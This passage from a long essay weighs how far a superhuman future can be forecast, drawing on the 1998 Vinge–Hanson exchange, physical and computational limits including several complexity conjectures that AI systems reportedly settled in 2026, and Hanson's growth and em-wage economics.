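In his post of 7 September, Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, although Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", so he turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might build superhuman minds over the next billion years and that we would find the resulting world very hard to envision. But Vinge expected such minds within a few decades, and expected them to transform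 themselves and their world within a few years after that. Hanson thought few people would endorse this and that Vinge had given little argument for it.

Hanson was right that timing matters. If the transformation took three centuries, each generation could see some way ahead and correct its forecasts as it went. If it took three years, a forecast made in the first year might be useless before anyone had time to revise it. But the speed of the change is a separate question from whether a person could understand its result, so discussing timing did not resolve the disagreement about goldfish.

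Vinge answered on 16 September in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list. He repeated his two points and added that they did not specify or restrict the form of the superhuman world. He liked to speculate about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. He also ranked the possibilities as he would bet on them that week, though he called betting "really foolish". He put a very hard takeoff from a network of many small linked devices first. Second, he put no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. After these he listed two gentler routes, the amplification of human intelligence and "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that humans and their machines are growing into a single organism.

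About half an hour later Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle." He wrote that he had tried to focus the discussion by concentrating on one person's concept, and had wrongly assumed that the concept was specific enough. By "singularity", Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but Hanson thought they were not part of the concept, and Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

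The complaint is fair to the two points as Vinge had worded them, since a claim that leaves the form of the future completely open is hard to test. It is somewhat unfair to his replies as a whole, because he had also defended a fast transition by repeating his comparison between natural selection, human thought and computer simulation, though Hanson considered this a rephrasing of the 1993 essay. Vinge had also publicly conceded a good deal, which is one reason there was less to argue about by the middle of the month.

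Yudkowsky also criticized Hanson's method. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he protested that Vinge was busy and that a coherent analysis from a supporter should count as well. He wrote that, for Hanson, the Singularity was "a concept in Vinge's mind". Hanson had explained his approach on 11 September. He said many people saw big, fast change coming, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so discussions broke up into lists of possibilities and no single view got enough criticism.

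On 20 September Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen commentators, joked that he had found out what would happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He said the coin had confirmed, among other things, that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans. If the future were strictly unpredictable, Porter's method would be as good as any other.

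### Vinge's later statements

Vinge did not permanently adopt the milder wording of 1998. He returned to "intrinsically unknowable" in his 2003 interview with Blaschke, though his 2005 slides contain only the comparative claim. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of Vinge's 2007 talk, Brand reports that Vinge still expected a transformation so profound "that the other side of it is unknowable". "Unknowable" may be Brand's word, but Vinge's own text for the talk includes the line about opera and the flatworm, which is hardly milder.

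In the 2008 interview with David Orban, Vinge said that he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. He explained that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon. Hanson's 1998 reply applies here unchanged, since a goldfish cannot understand any interview.

These statements show no steady trend. Vinge seems to have held both views for at least a decade, expecting the strong one to prove true but prepared to defend the mild one. He did say that the future is unknowable, but when several commentators challenged that claim in 1998, he retreated to saying it would be "less understandable".

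## What physics and computation theory still rule out

In his comment in the 1998 exchange, Michael Nielsen defended prediction without assuming anything about what superhuman minds want or how they think. He took "unknowable" to mean strictly unpredictable, so any good reason to think one outcome more likely than another counts against the claim that the future is unknowable. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, observers thought that Clinton was much more likely to win than Dole. Theorems and physical laws also provide such reasons, because they rule out some outcomes for every kind of mind. Nielsen therefore thought that people could make useful predictions about a world dominated by superhuman machines, though perhaps much less reliable ones than before.

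He also criticized what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, the idea that thinking ahead is pointless because new technology will make possible everything physics allows. He replied that even if the premise is true, people have a poor understanding of what physics allows and can learn more about it now.

### Light and copying

Nielsen's first example was the speed of light. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about the order of two events if no light signal could travel from one to the other. If a message could travel faster than light, some observers would see it arrive before it left, and a relay between two such observers could return an answer before anyone had asked the question. Nielsen concluded that faster-than-light signals are very likely impossible. Benford also wrote in his comment that those who pass through the Singularity "won't fly faster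 than light".

The light-speed limit allows numerical forecasts. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so no mind on Earth can get a reply from there in less than about 8.4 years. If the first superhuman mind appears in 2050, nothing it does can affect a planet 100 light-years away before 2150. The colonization wave that Bostrom predicted can't spread faster than light, even though nobody knows how the ships would work.

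Signal delay matters more to a faster mind. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a question and its answer take 2.6 seconds. That would feel like about a month to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, which is Vinge's example. He expected superhuman minds to merge over links with extremely high bandwidth, but more bandwidth does not shorten the wait. A fast mind spread between the Earth and the Moon would have to leave most of its decisions to its local parts.

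Nielsen's second example was copying. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Write 0 and 1 for two distinguishable states of a particle, which can also be in a combination of them, (0 + 1)/√2. Suppose that a copier turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the copier acts on each part of a combination separately, so it produces

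(00 + 11)/√2

Two true copies of the combination would instead be

(0 + 1)/√2 × (0 + 1)/√2 = (00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2

These are different states, so a device that copies 0 and 1 correctly fails on the combination.

The proof uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen argued that people can discover new limits on future technology without discovering new physics or being able to describe the technology.

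### A problem with no shortcut

Nielsen's third example, Succinct Circuit Value, comes from computer science. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which combines one or two bits into a new bit. Someone with the whole circuit written out can find its output by working through the gates in order. In the succinct version, they get only a short program that takes a gate's number and returns what the gate does and which gates feed into it. If gate numbers are 400 bits long, a program of a page or two can describe a circuit with 2⁴⁰⁰ gates, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰.

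No method is fast for all of these circuits, though some have a simple pattern that reveals the answer. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length, such as its square or cube. A fast method for Succinct Circuit Value would speed up every computation that takes exponential time, because a short description can encode any of them. But some of these computations provably cannot be sped up. One example is a program that reads the text of any faster program, works out what that program would answer when given its own text, and gives the opposite answer, so every faster program disagrees with it on at least one input.

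Nielsen wrote that researchers had proved the same for quantum computers, but the known proofs don't go that far. An ordinary computer with modest memory can do anything a fast quantum computer can do, though it may take enormously longer. So Succinct Circuit Value would be hard for quantum computers if some exponential-time problems need more than modest memory. Almost all experts believe that some do, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow and Gasarch treat even an easier statement of this kind as a belief in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) and in earlier posts on their computational complexity blog.

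A quantum computer can also make random choices, so a proof for quantum computers would have to cover ordinary computers that do the same. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson notes that the general question of whether random choices speed up computation was still open after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-made proofs in October 2026 (Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*). Nielsen's example is therefore a proved limit for ordinary computers that follow fixed rules, and a conjectured one for quantum computers. A proved limit follows from a theorem or a well-tested physical law, while a conjectured limit is one that experts believe without either.

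Even the proved part covers only how the number of steps grows as descriptions get longer. It does not establish how long any particular circuit takes, so it cannot by itself show that a circuit with 2⁴⁰⁰ gates is out of reach.

### Limits in steps and joules

Physics limits how fast a machine of a given mass and size can compute and how much it can store. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast one kilogram of matter could compute if a machine could use all of its energy. A system with energy E needs at least h/4E of time to change into a distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. One kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²), which allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second. Lloyd also calculated that a kilogram occupying one litre could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. The machine would be a fireball at more than 500 million degrees, and he did not suggest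 that anyone could build it.

At Lloyd's limit, a computer as heavy as the Sun could take about 10⁸¹ steps per second. It would still need 7.6 × 10³¹ years to work through the circuit's 2⁴⁰⁰ gates one by one, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A superhuman mind could solve the problem only by finding a shortcut for that particular circuit.

Another limit concerns energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the lost disorder has to reappear in the surroundings. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, a warm room, this is

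1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If a civilization captured all of it and spent it on erasing bits at 300 K, it could pay for

3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second

This limit applies only to erasures at that temperature, not to all thought powered by the Sun, and a computer does not have to erase much. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a machine can keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear its memory. In principle, such a reversible computer could take far more steps for the same energy.

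A colder computer also gets more erasures per joule. The Sun's output could power ten times as many at 30 K as at 300 K, but the machine would have to be much larger, because a surface at 30 K radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre. Radiating away the Sun's whole output at 300 K takes a sphere with a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 30 K the radius would have to be about 170 times that distance, and a signal would take two days to cross the sphere instead of half an hour. Superhuman engineers could choose either design, but they would face the same trade-off between energy and delay.

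### Believed limits in 2026

Most limits that computer scientists use are conjectures, and in October 2026 AI systems overturned several of the best known. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The hypothesis concerned a problem called 3-SAT. A caterer has n yes-or-no decisions to make about a menu. Each guest names three wishes, such as "fish, no nuts, or red wine", and is content if at least one comes true. The caterer wants to know whether any menu will satisfy everyone. Trying all the menus takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. According to Fortnow's account, OpenAI's algorithm needs about

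2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c.

The fraction shrinks very slowly as n grows. If C is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, it equals 1 when n is 65,536, which is no gain over trying every menu. It falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Although the hypothesis is false, the algorithm would not save a caterer any time. Using the paper's actual settings, Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

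Multiplication was a similar case. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen had predicted this in 1971, and experts widely believed that no method could be faster. OpenAI's October release included a method that takes about n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, with κ = 2⁻⁸², and other contributors soon raised κ to about 2⁻¹⁴·⁴. For numbers a billion bits long, even the improved method would save less than 0.02 percent of the steps, and its overhead could easily exceed that saving.

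A model from the AI company Anthropic supplied the key idea for faster methods for two other problems. One of them, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had believed for decades that this takes essentially n² steps, but the new method takes about n^1.9992. For a trillion numbers, that is about 2 percent fewer steps, not counting overhead.

Other results in the same months added limits. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns equations such as x − y = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. According to the conjecture, even if some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. OpenAI's model proved the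 conjecture, again with a Lean proof, although specialists took weeks to understand the argument.

The result limits approximation as well as exact answers. Suppose someone wants to split a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. A known fast method always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best division does. The Unique Games theorem implies that guaranteeing a noticeably better percentage is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast solution, no mind can write a fast program for an ordinary computer with that guarantee. If P = NP, this limit disappears along with many others.

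A further result ruled out some quantum speedups. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers have no very large advantage in computing yes-or-no properties of huge sets of random bits. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported that AI had proved the conjecture. He noted that most experts had not expected such speedups.

OpenAI's model also proved that no program, even with unlimited time, can decide for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients whether it has a solution in fractions. This extends a kind of limit that Nielsen had mentioned. A superhuman mind that works by computation might solve any number of these equations, but it cannot have a method that works for all of them.

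Many experts underestimated the limit on how fast matrices can be multiplied. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and any method needs at least about n², because the answer has n² entries. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent could come arbitrarily close to 2. OpenAI's model lowered the exponent to 2.25 in October and proved in November that it can go no lower. For tables with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is ten times as large as n². Gasarch points out that the proof covers methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole entries, but not methods that work on individual bits, though he thinks the same limit probably holds for those too.

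| Limit | Before October 2026 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No signal outruns light | Well-tested physical law | Unchanged |
| No device copies unknown quantum states | Theorem of quantum mechanics | Unchanged |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | Widely believed | Refuted |
| Multiplying n-bit numbers takes about n log n steps | Widely believed | Refuted |
| 3SUM takes essentially n² steps | Widely believed | Refuted |
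| Unique Games is NP-hard | Experts disagreed | Proved |
| Multiplying n × n tables takes about n^2.25 steps | Many experts expected no such limit | Proved for arithmetic methods |
| P ≠ NP | Widely believed | Open |

P versus NP is still the most important open case. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) says that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent. His confidence rose to 96 percent in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related statement about algebraic formulas. A day later he wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but on 3 December he repeated his view that nobody will prove it in his lifetime.

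### How far to trust a believed limit

These results give a forecaster reason to ask why experts believe in a limit. Gasarch published notes, written two years earlier, on why he believed four such conjectures. His main evidence for 3SUM was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. He found the case for P ≠ NP more compelling because tens of thousands of problems in NP, from scheduling to map coloring, are equivalent, so a fast method for any one of them would solve them all. Only about 15 to 20 problems were equivalent to 3SUM in this way. The three beliefs that rested mostly on failed searches turned out to be false, while P ≠ NP has not been refuted.

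The AI systems found methods that human researchers had missed for decades, so failed human searches are now weaker evidence about what a greater mind could find. But the results above do not show how often believed limits fail, because a list of solved problems leaves out every conjecture the systems tried and failed to resolve. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372 groups of them.

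How precisely a forecast states the limit also matters. The prediction that no mind would ever multiply in fewer than n log n steps was wrong, but a forecast based on the same belief, that no new algorithm would make multiplication a thousand times faster, has barely been weakened so far. The October refutations moved the limits by tiny amounts, or only for inputs too large to exist, so forecasts that left a wide margin survived them. A wide margin may not always be enough. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, but a fast algorithm is also possible, and it would overturn forecasts however wide their margin.

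Most of the codes that protect messages today are safe only if certain problems are hard to solve, and nobody has proved that they are. Anyone who trusts encryption to keep medical records private for fifty years is relying on a conjectured limit. Aaronson expects some of the coming AI-made algorithms to break codes now in use. Quantum cryptography relies instead on the no-cloning theorem, which means that an eavesdropper cannot copy the particles in transit and pass the originals on undisturbed. Even a superhuman eavesdropper could not do this, though it could still get the message by bribing the recipient.

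### Vinge's answers

Vinge told Benford that some apparent barriers may be misconceptions and that there may be "problems we do not guess". The events of 2026 supported both claims. The n log n barrier in multiplication was a misconception, and few people had guessed the 2.25 barrier in matrix multiplication.

He did not separate proved limits from conjectured ones, but physical limits can mislead people too. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had most probably shone for less than 100 million years. It is about 4.6 billion years old. Thomson relied on the conservation of energy, which physicists still accept, but also on a list of possible energy sources that left out nuclear fusion. A physical limit is safest when it does not depend on a list of known mechanisms. The speed of light meets this test, and so does the copying theorem, whose proof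 applies to any device that obeys quantum mechanics.

Vinge accepted Nielsen's examples of unattainable goals but added that "extreme successes are possible". He was also more cautious about physics than his reputation suggests. He told Damien Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or compute with infinite numbers, although such things no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. This guess is consistent with physical limits, because signals take less time to travel between parts that are closer together.

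But the same limits allow many other choices. A superhuman mind could live on a neutron star, build a cold sphere around the Sun, or stay on Earth and use less power than a city. A forecaster can use the limits to rule out some actions, but needs to know something about such minds' aims and circumstances to predict which of the remaining actions they will take.

Nielsen wrote that the constraints he had described were "arguably not so interesting", and he was not sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve. He noted that scientists had already found such changes hard to forecast in existing societies, let alone in an incredibly different one.

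## What economics can say about a superhuman world

Nielsen doubted that anyone could say much about economic institutions after the Singularity, but Hanson thought economists could say a good deal. Hanson trained as a physicist and wrote artificial-intelligence software for nine years before he became an economist. Since the 1990s he has applied ordinary economic theory to a world of machine minds. The theory might apply beyond Vinge's horizon because much of it concerns the circumstances agents face, such as how many rivals they have, and requires few assumptions about how they think.

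### Scarcity, competition and selection

Physics limits the energy available to any mind, and energy used for one computation can't be used for another. An agent with more uses for energy than its supply can cover must therefore give some of them up, however intelligent it is. A forecaster can expect it to avoid what it regards as waste, even if she doesn't know what it wants the energy for.

Competition allows more specific forecasts. Suppose ten superhuman firms sell the same computing service, which costs each a dollar an hour to provide. If one charges five dollars, another can take its customers by charging four, and the price falls toward a dollar. Humans may be unable to follow the firms' strategies, but a price of five dollars can last only if the firms collude. Very intelligent firms might be better at colluding than human ones, so this forecast is not certain.

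Selection can make outcomes predictable even if the agents don't choose well. Suppose half of a group of machines spend their spare income on building more machines and grow in number by 10 percent a year, while the other half spend it on contemplation and grow by 1 percent. After a century, there will be about 5,100 machines of the first kind for every one of the second. Someone who knew only the growth rates, and that each machine's successors would resemble it, could predict which kind would run most of the economy.

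These arguments assume that resources are limited, that there are several independent agents, and that their goals are fairly stable. Limited resources are the safest assumption, though a mind with modest aims might have all it wants. Unstable goals would be a bigger problem, because we can't use what a mind buys now to forecast its behavior if it seeks energy this year and solitude the next.

Dan Clemmensen, a member of the Extropians list, challenged Hanson's assumptions in July 1998. Hanson had cited one of his papers as an example of mathematical prediction about life after the Singularity. In *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen praised the paper but objected that it rested on "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about a superintelligence, chiefly that it wants to expand and that there is more than one. He argued that even if Hanson's conclusions followed from these assumptions, a superintelligence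 might infer by introspection that all superintelligences would want to merge. Hanson had also written that today's banking experts know things relevant to banking after the Singularity. Clemmensen guessed that a single superintelligence would have no use for banks.

Hanson can answer part of this objection by appealing to selection. Not every superintelligence has to want to expand, because if only some do, they will come to own most of the resources. But selection works only if there are competitors, so he can't use it to show that there will be more than one mind.

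According to a funding proposal for Hanson's research, published by Open Philanthropy, economics mainly analyzes "multi-polar" scenarios, those with many independent powers. A mind that controlled everything would still face scarcity and have to divide its energy among its projects. But it would pay no wages and could not go bankrupt, so most of what economists know about markets would not apply to it. A forecaster would have to start from the mind's values, as Bostrom proposed. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length in late 2008 whether one machine could get that far ahead of everyone else. Hanson doubted it because he thought most innovation consists of many small gains spread across the economy.

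### A jump in output or faster growth

Vinge expected progress to accelerate because machines would think faster than people. In his 1998 comment, Hanson replied that a gain in intelligence or speed makes some kinds of production cheaper, and that a one-time fall in costs gives a one-time jump in output but does not by itself make the economy grow faster afterwards.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 3 percent a year. By year 10 it produces 134. If new machines then raise all productivity by half, it produces 202 instead. In year 20 it produces 271 instead of 181, which is still 50 percent more, and it is still growing by 3 percent a year. If the machines had instead raised the growth rate to 6 percent, output would have caught up with this path about 14 years after they arrived, then pulled further ahead.

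Hanson also criticized the scenario in which an engineer makes herself 1 percent smarter, then uses her new ability to do it again sooner. This leads to an explosion only if each improvement is as easy as the last, and people usually make the easiest improvements first. He pointed out that average IQ scores had risen greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet hardware had not improved faster, because the design problems had also become harder.

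On the mailing list, Hanson added that growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of human brains. Finney answered that computers might have had little effect so far because their total power was tiny compared with that of all human brains. Once it was thousands or millions of times greater, they might solve problems faster by a similar factor. Hanson found this plausible but said that if total computer power kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

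Hanson's examples show that greater intelligence need not produce an explosion. They are weaker evidence about machines that can redesign themselves, because nobody in the twentieth century could redesign their own brain. In *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, Hanson wrote that he had never said the Singularity would not happen, only that its supporters had not clearly defined it or given a coherent argument for it. The best argument for it that he could offer himself, quoted in the reply *Re: Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, was that growth is limited by how fast the labor force can grow, and that machine workers would remove this limit.

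In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson had already worked out how broad a new technology's effects would have to be to produce very fast growth. People who expect to be richer next year need a larger reward for saving now. In his model, the return they demand is about 3 percent plus the growth rate of consumption per person. With growth at 2 percent, savers want 5 percent. With growth at 100 percent, they would want 103 percent, and even the worst funded project would have to return that much. A technology that transformed only a few industries could not raise returns so widely. Hanson thought that all new technologies together might do so in about a century and a half.

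Machine workers are a good candidate because almost every project uses labor. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapted a standard growth model to include them. In simplified notation, the steady growth rate is

g = (a + h·n + m·c) / (1 − k − m)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population, and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights h, m and k state how strongly output responds to human labor, computers and other capital. A weight of 0.25, for example, means that 1 percent more of that input raises output by about 0.25 percent. Hanson set a at 1 percent and n at 1.5 percent, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 34.7 percent. With h = 0.25, m = 0.02 and k = 0.5, the result is close to ordinary experience:

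(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 percent a year

If computers can do every human job, labor's weight moves to them, so h becomes 0 and m becomes 0.27:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 percent a year

The economy would then double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. This growth continues because investors can keep adding machine workers as their price falls. The machines need only be as capable as people, and the equation has no term for them becoming more intelligent. But the result depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If prices halved only every ten years, the same formula would give annual growth of about 12.5 percent.

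### Past changes of pace

Hanson also made a forecast that did not rely on any theory of machines. On 5 June 1998, he told the mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that economic history looked like a series of periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He thought another might begin within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson's preferred model has three human eras. For comparison, he included the earlier growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.

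| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145-fold |

If the next speed-up is as large as one of the earlier ones, the new doubling time will be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, but in the model it is still partway through a slow transition to the full industrial rate.

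The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. A simpler model, which added exponential curves together, gave next doubling times from about 18 days to four years. Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The economy grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The simpler model predicted 35-fold growth, and the one he preferred predicted only 22-fold.

Neither test shows whether the method can predict a new era, but there is one rough way to check. A forecaster in 1700 who knew that growth had sped up about 250-fold between hunting and farming could have divided farming's 900-year doubling time by 250 and predicted a future doubling time of 3.6 years. That would have been about four times too fast, but far closer than assuming that farming's pace would last forever. One success is weak evidence, especially because our figures for the hunting era are very uncertain.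 She also could not have used this method to foresee inventions such as railways or antibiotics.

Hanson presented the argument to a wider audience in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He took the current doubling time as 15 years and expected the next era to be 60 to 250 times as fast, so that the economy would double "in somewhere from a week to a month". But those figures give a range of about three weeks to three months, since 15 years is about 5,480 days, and dividing that by 250 and by 60 gives 22 and 91 days. Hanson may have used the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier paper, which would give 9 to 38 days.

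The error greatly changes the implied annual growth. An economy that doubles every 91 days grows 16-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 22 days grows about 100,000-fold. One that doubled every week would grow more than 10¹⁵-fold and would soon run into physical limits. But any of these rates would be a complete break with the past, so the correction does not affect Hanson's main claim. On his blog, Hanson complained of a different exaggeration. The printed article has him "expect" a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whereas his last draft said only that an equally dramatic one "may" come.

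He thought a new era would most likely come from machines able to replace human labor or greatly improve it, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Improvements in manufacturing alone would matter much less. He compared human jobs to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. Each job the sea covers makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time. But if many jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small rise in the sea can let machines take over nearly all of them at once.

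### The wages of copies

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, or ems, which are working copies of human brains run on computers. Building the first might cost billions of dollars, but he guessed that the millionth copy might cost only thousands. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting society in detail. Its central economic claim is that cheap copying drives wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy.

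Suppose that a million accountants earn $50 an hour, so employers spend $50 million an hour on accounting. An em accountant does the same work and costs $1 an hour in computer rental, electricity and repairs. At the current wage, anyone who runs another copy makes a profit of $49 an hour, so investors add copies. If spending on accounting stays the same, wages fall as follows:

| Accountants at work | Wage per hour | Profit per hour from one more copy |
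|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 | $49 |
| 5 million | $10 | $9 |
| 25 million | $2 | $1 |
| 50 million | $1 | $0 |

Once the wage reaches $1, investors stop adding copies. If demand then grows tenfold, wages rise, but investors soon bring the number of accountants to 500 million and the wage back to $1. If computers become half as expensive, the wage falls to 50 cents. A human accountant can't charge more than this for the same work, and she can't live on it. Human wages haven't fallen this way because raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, and output has been able to grow faster than the population.

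The prediction depends on competition among those who make the copies. If one company owned the only good scan of an accountant, it could run 2.5 million copies and charge $20 an hour for each. A government could also limit copying. Hanson thought that without strict worldwide enforcement, the huge profits would create a large black market. This is plausible when a copy costs $1 to run and earns $50, but a country with tight control over its computers might still enforce the limit.

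Low wages need not make humans poor, because they could live on income from their property. If humans kept even 5 percent of an economy that grew a hundredfold, their share would be five times the size of the original economy. Ford (2009), in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*, asked who would buy the economy's output once most people had lost their wages. He noted that Hanson assumes consumers own capital. Hanson's answer applies to humans as a group, but a family with no savings would get none of the income. It also depends on courts protecting human property while machines do nearly all the work, which selection and competition do not guarantee.

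The economist Kling (2008) rejected the idea of ems. He argued that a brain depends on its body's experiences, so an emulator that had not learned to catch a baseball in his body could not direct that body to catch one. A commenter on his post replied that an artificial brain that could learn to do so in a year or two would be impressive enough. If Kling is right, much of the social detail in *The Age of Em* is wrong, because Hanson derived it from how humans behave. The wage argument would still hold, because it applies to any capable worker that is cheap to copy, including a program that does not resemble a brain.

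Hanson assumed that engineers would be able to copy brains long before they could redesign them. This lets him apply existing knowledge about people to the copies, or ems, though a typical em in the book thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. In Vinge's terms, the book is mostly about weak superhumanity. Hanson suggested that the age of em might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. A typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years, but humans would soon be past the period that the book forecasts in detail.

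Vinge commented on Hanson's 2008 article in the same issue of the magazine. As Hanson reported on his blog, Vinge wrote that concentrating on economics had produced "spectacular insights" and avoided much "distracting weirdness", but that "weirdness necessarily leaks into the latter part of his discussion." In that part, Hanson imagines billions of workers, each a few millimeters tall, living in the volume of a skyscraper. If docile minds prove the most productive, he writes, most of the population might be trillions of copies of a few very docile people.

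The weirdness of these scenes does not make them unpredictable. Hanson derived them from stated assumptions, and a reader can check each step. He reasons, for example, that small bodies save rent and that investors copy the workers who earn them the most. Vinge's remark works better as an argument about how far this reasoning can reach. The later parts of the article depend on more assumptions than the wage forecast does, and one false assumption could change the whole forecast.

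### Surges and bottlenecks

Hanson's ems can drive rapid growth only if the rest of the economy keeps up. In his 1998 comment, the philosopher Max More argued that it would not. A superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with people and companies much slower than itself. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became apparent, because they first had to reorganize their work. More wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," though he accepted that progress would accelerate impressively.

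The strictest form of this argument is arithmetic. Suppose a project takes 100 days and machines can do 90 days' worth of the work. If they do it ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If they do it instantly, the project still takes 10 days, a tenfold speed-up, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Automating 99 days' worth would allow up to a hundredfold speed-up, so forecasts of very rapid change depend mostly on how small the last slow part becomes.

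Hanson wrote in his 1998 paper on investment that even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the effect would be minor in the short term, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it. His growth model includes a milder bottleneck, in which customers insist on human service for some jobs, perhaps for status. If human labor keeps a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. At a weight of 0.15, the formula gives a doubling time of nearly five years.

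This bottleneck is mild because the model lets machines partly make up for a lack of human work. If machine work has a weight of 0.9 and human work a weight of 0.1, a millionfold increase in machine work alone raises output about 250,000-fold. In the 100-day project, by contrast, extra machine work cannot shorten the remaining 10 days. Much of the disagreement among growth economists is about which of these two cases the whole economy resembles.

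Tom Davidson's 2021 Coefficient Giving report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, examined what standard growth models predict if capital can replace labor very effectively. Most predict explosive growth, which Davidson defined as more than 30 percent a year. More capital produces more output, part of which becomes new capital, and a shortage of workers no longer slows the process.

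The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife edge". Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to a power α. If α is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If α is even slightly lower, growth eventually slows, and if it is higher, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Hanson's early work contains an example of this sensitivity. In a version of his model where technology improves with experience, lowering the weight of human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model has no steady growth rate at all.

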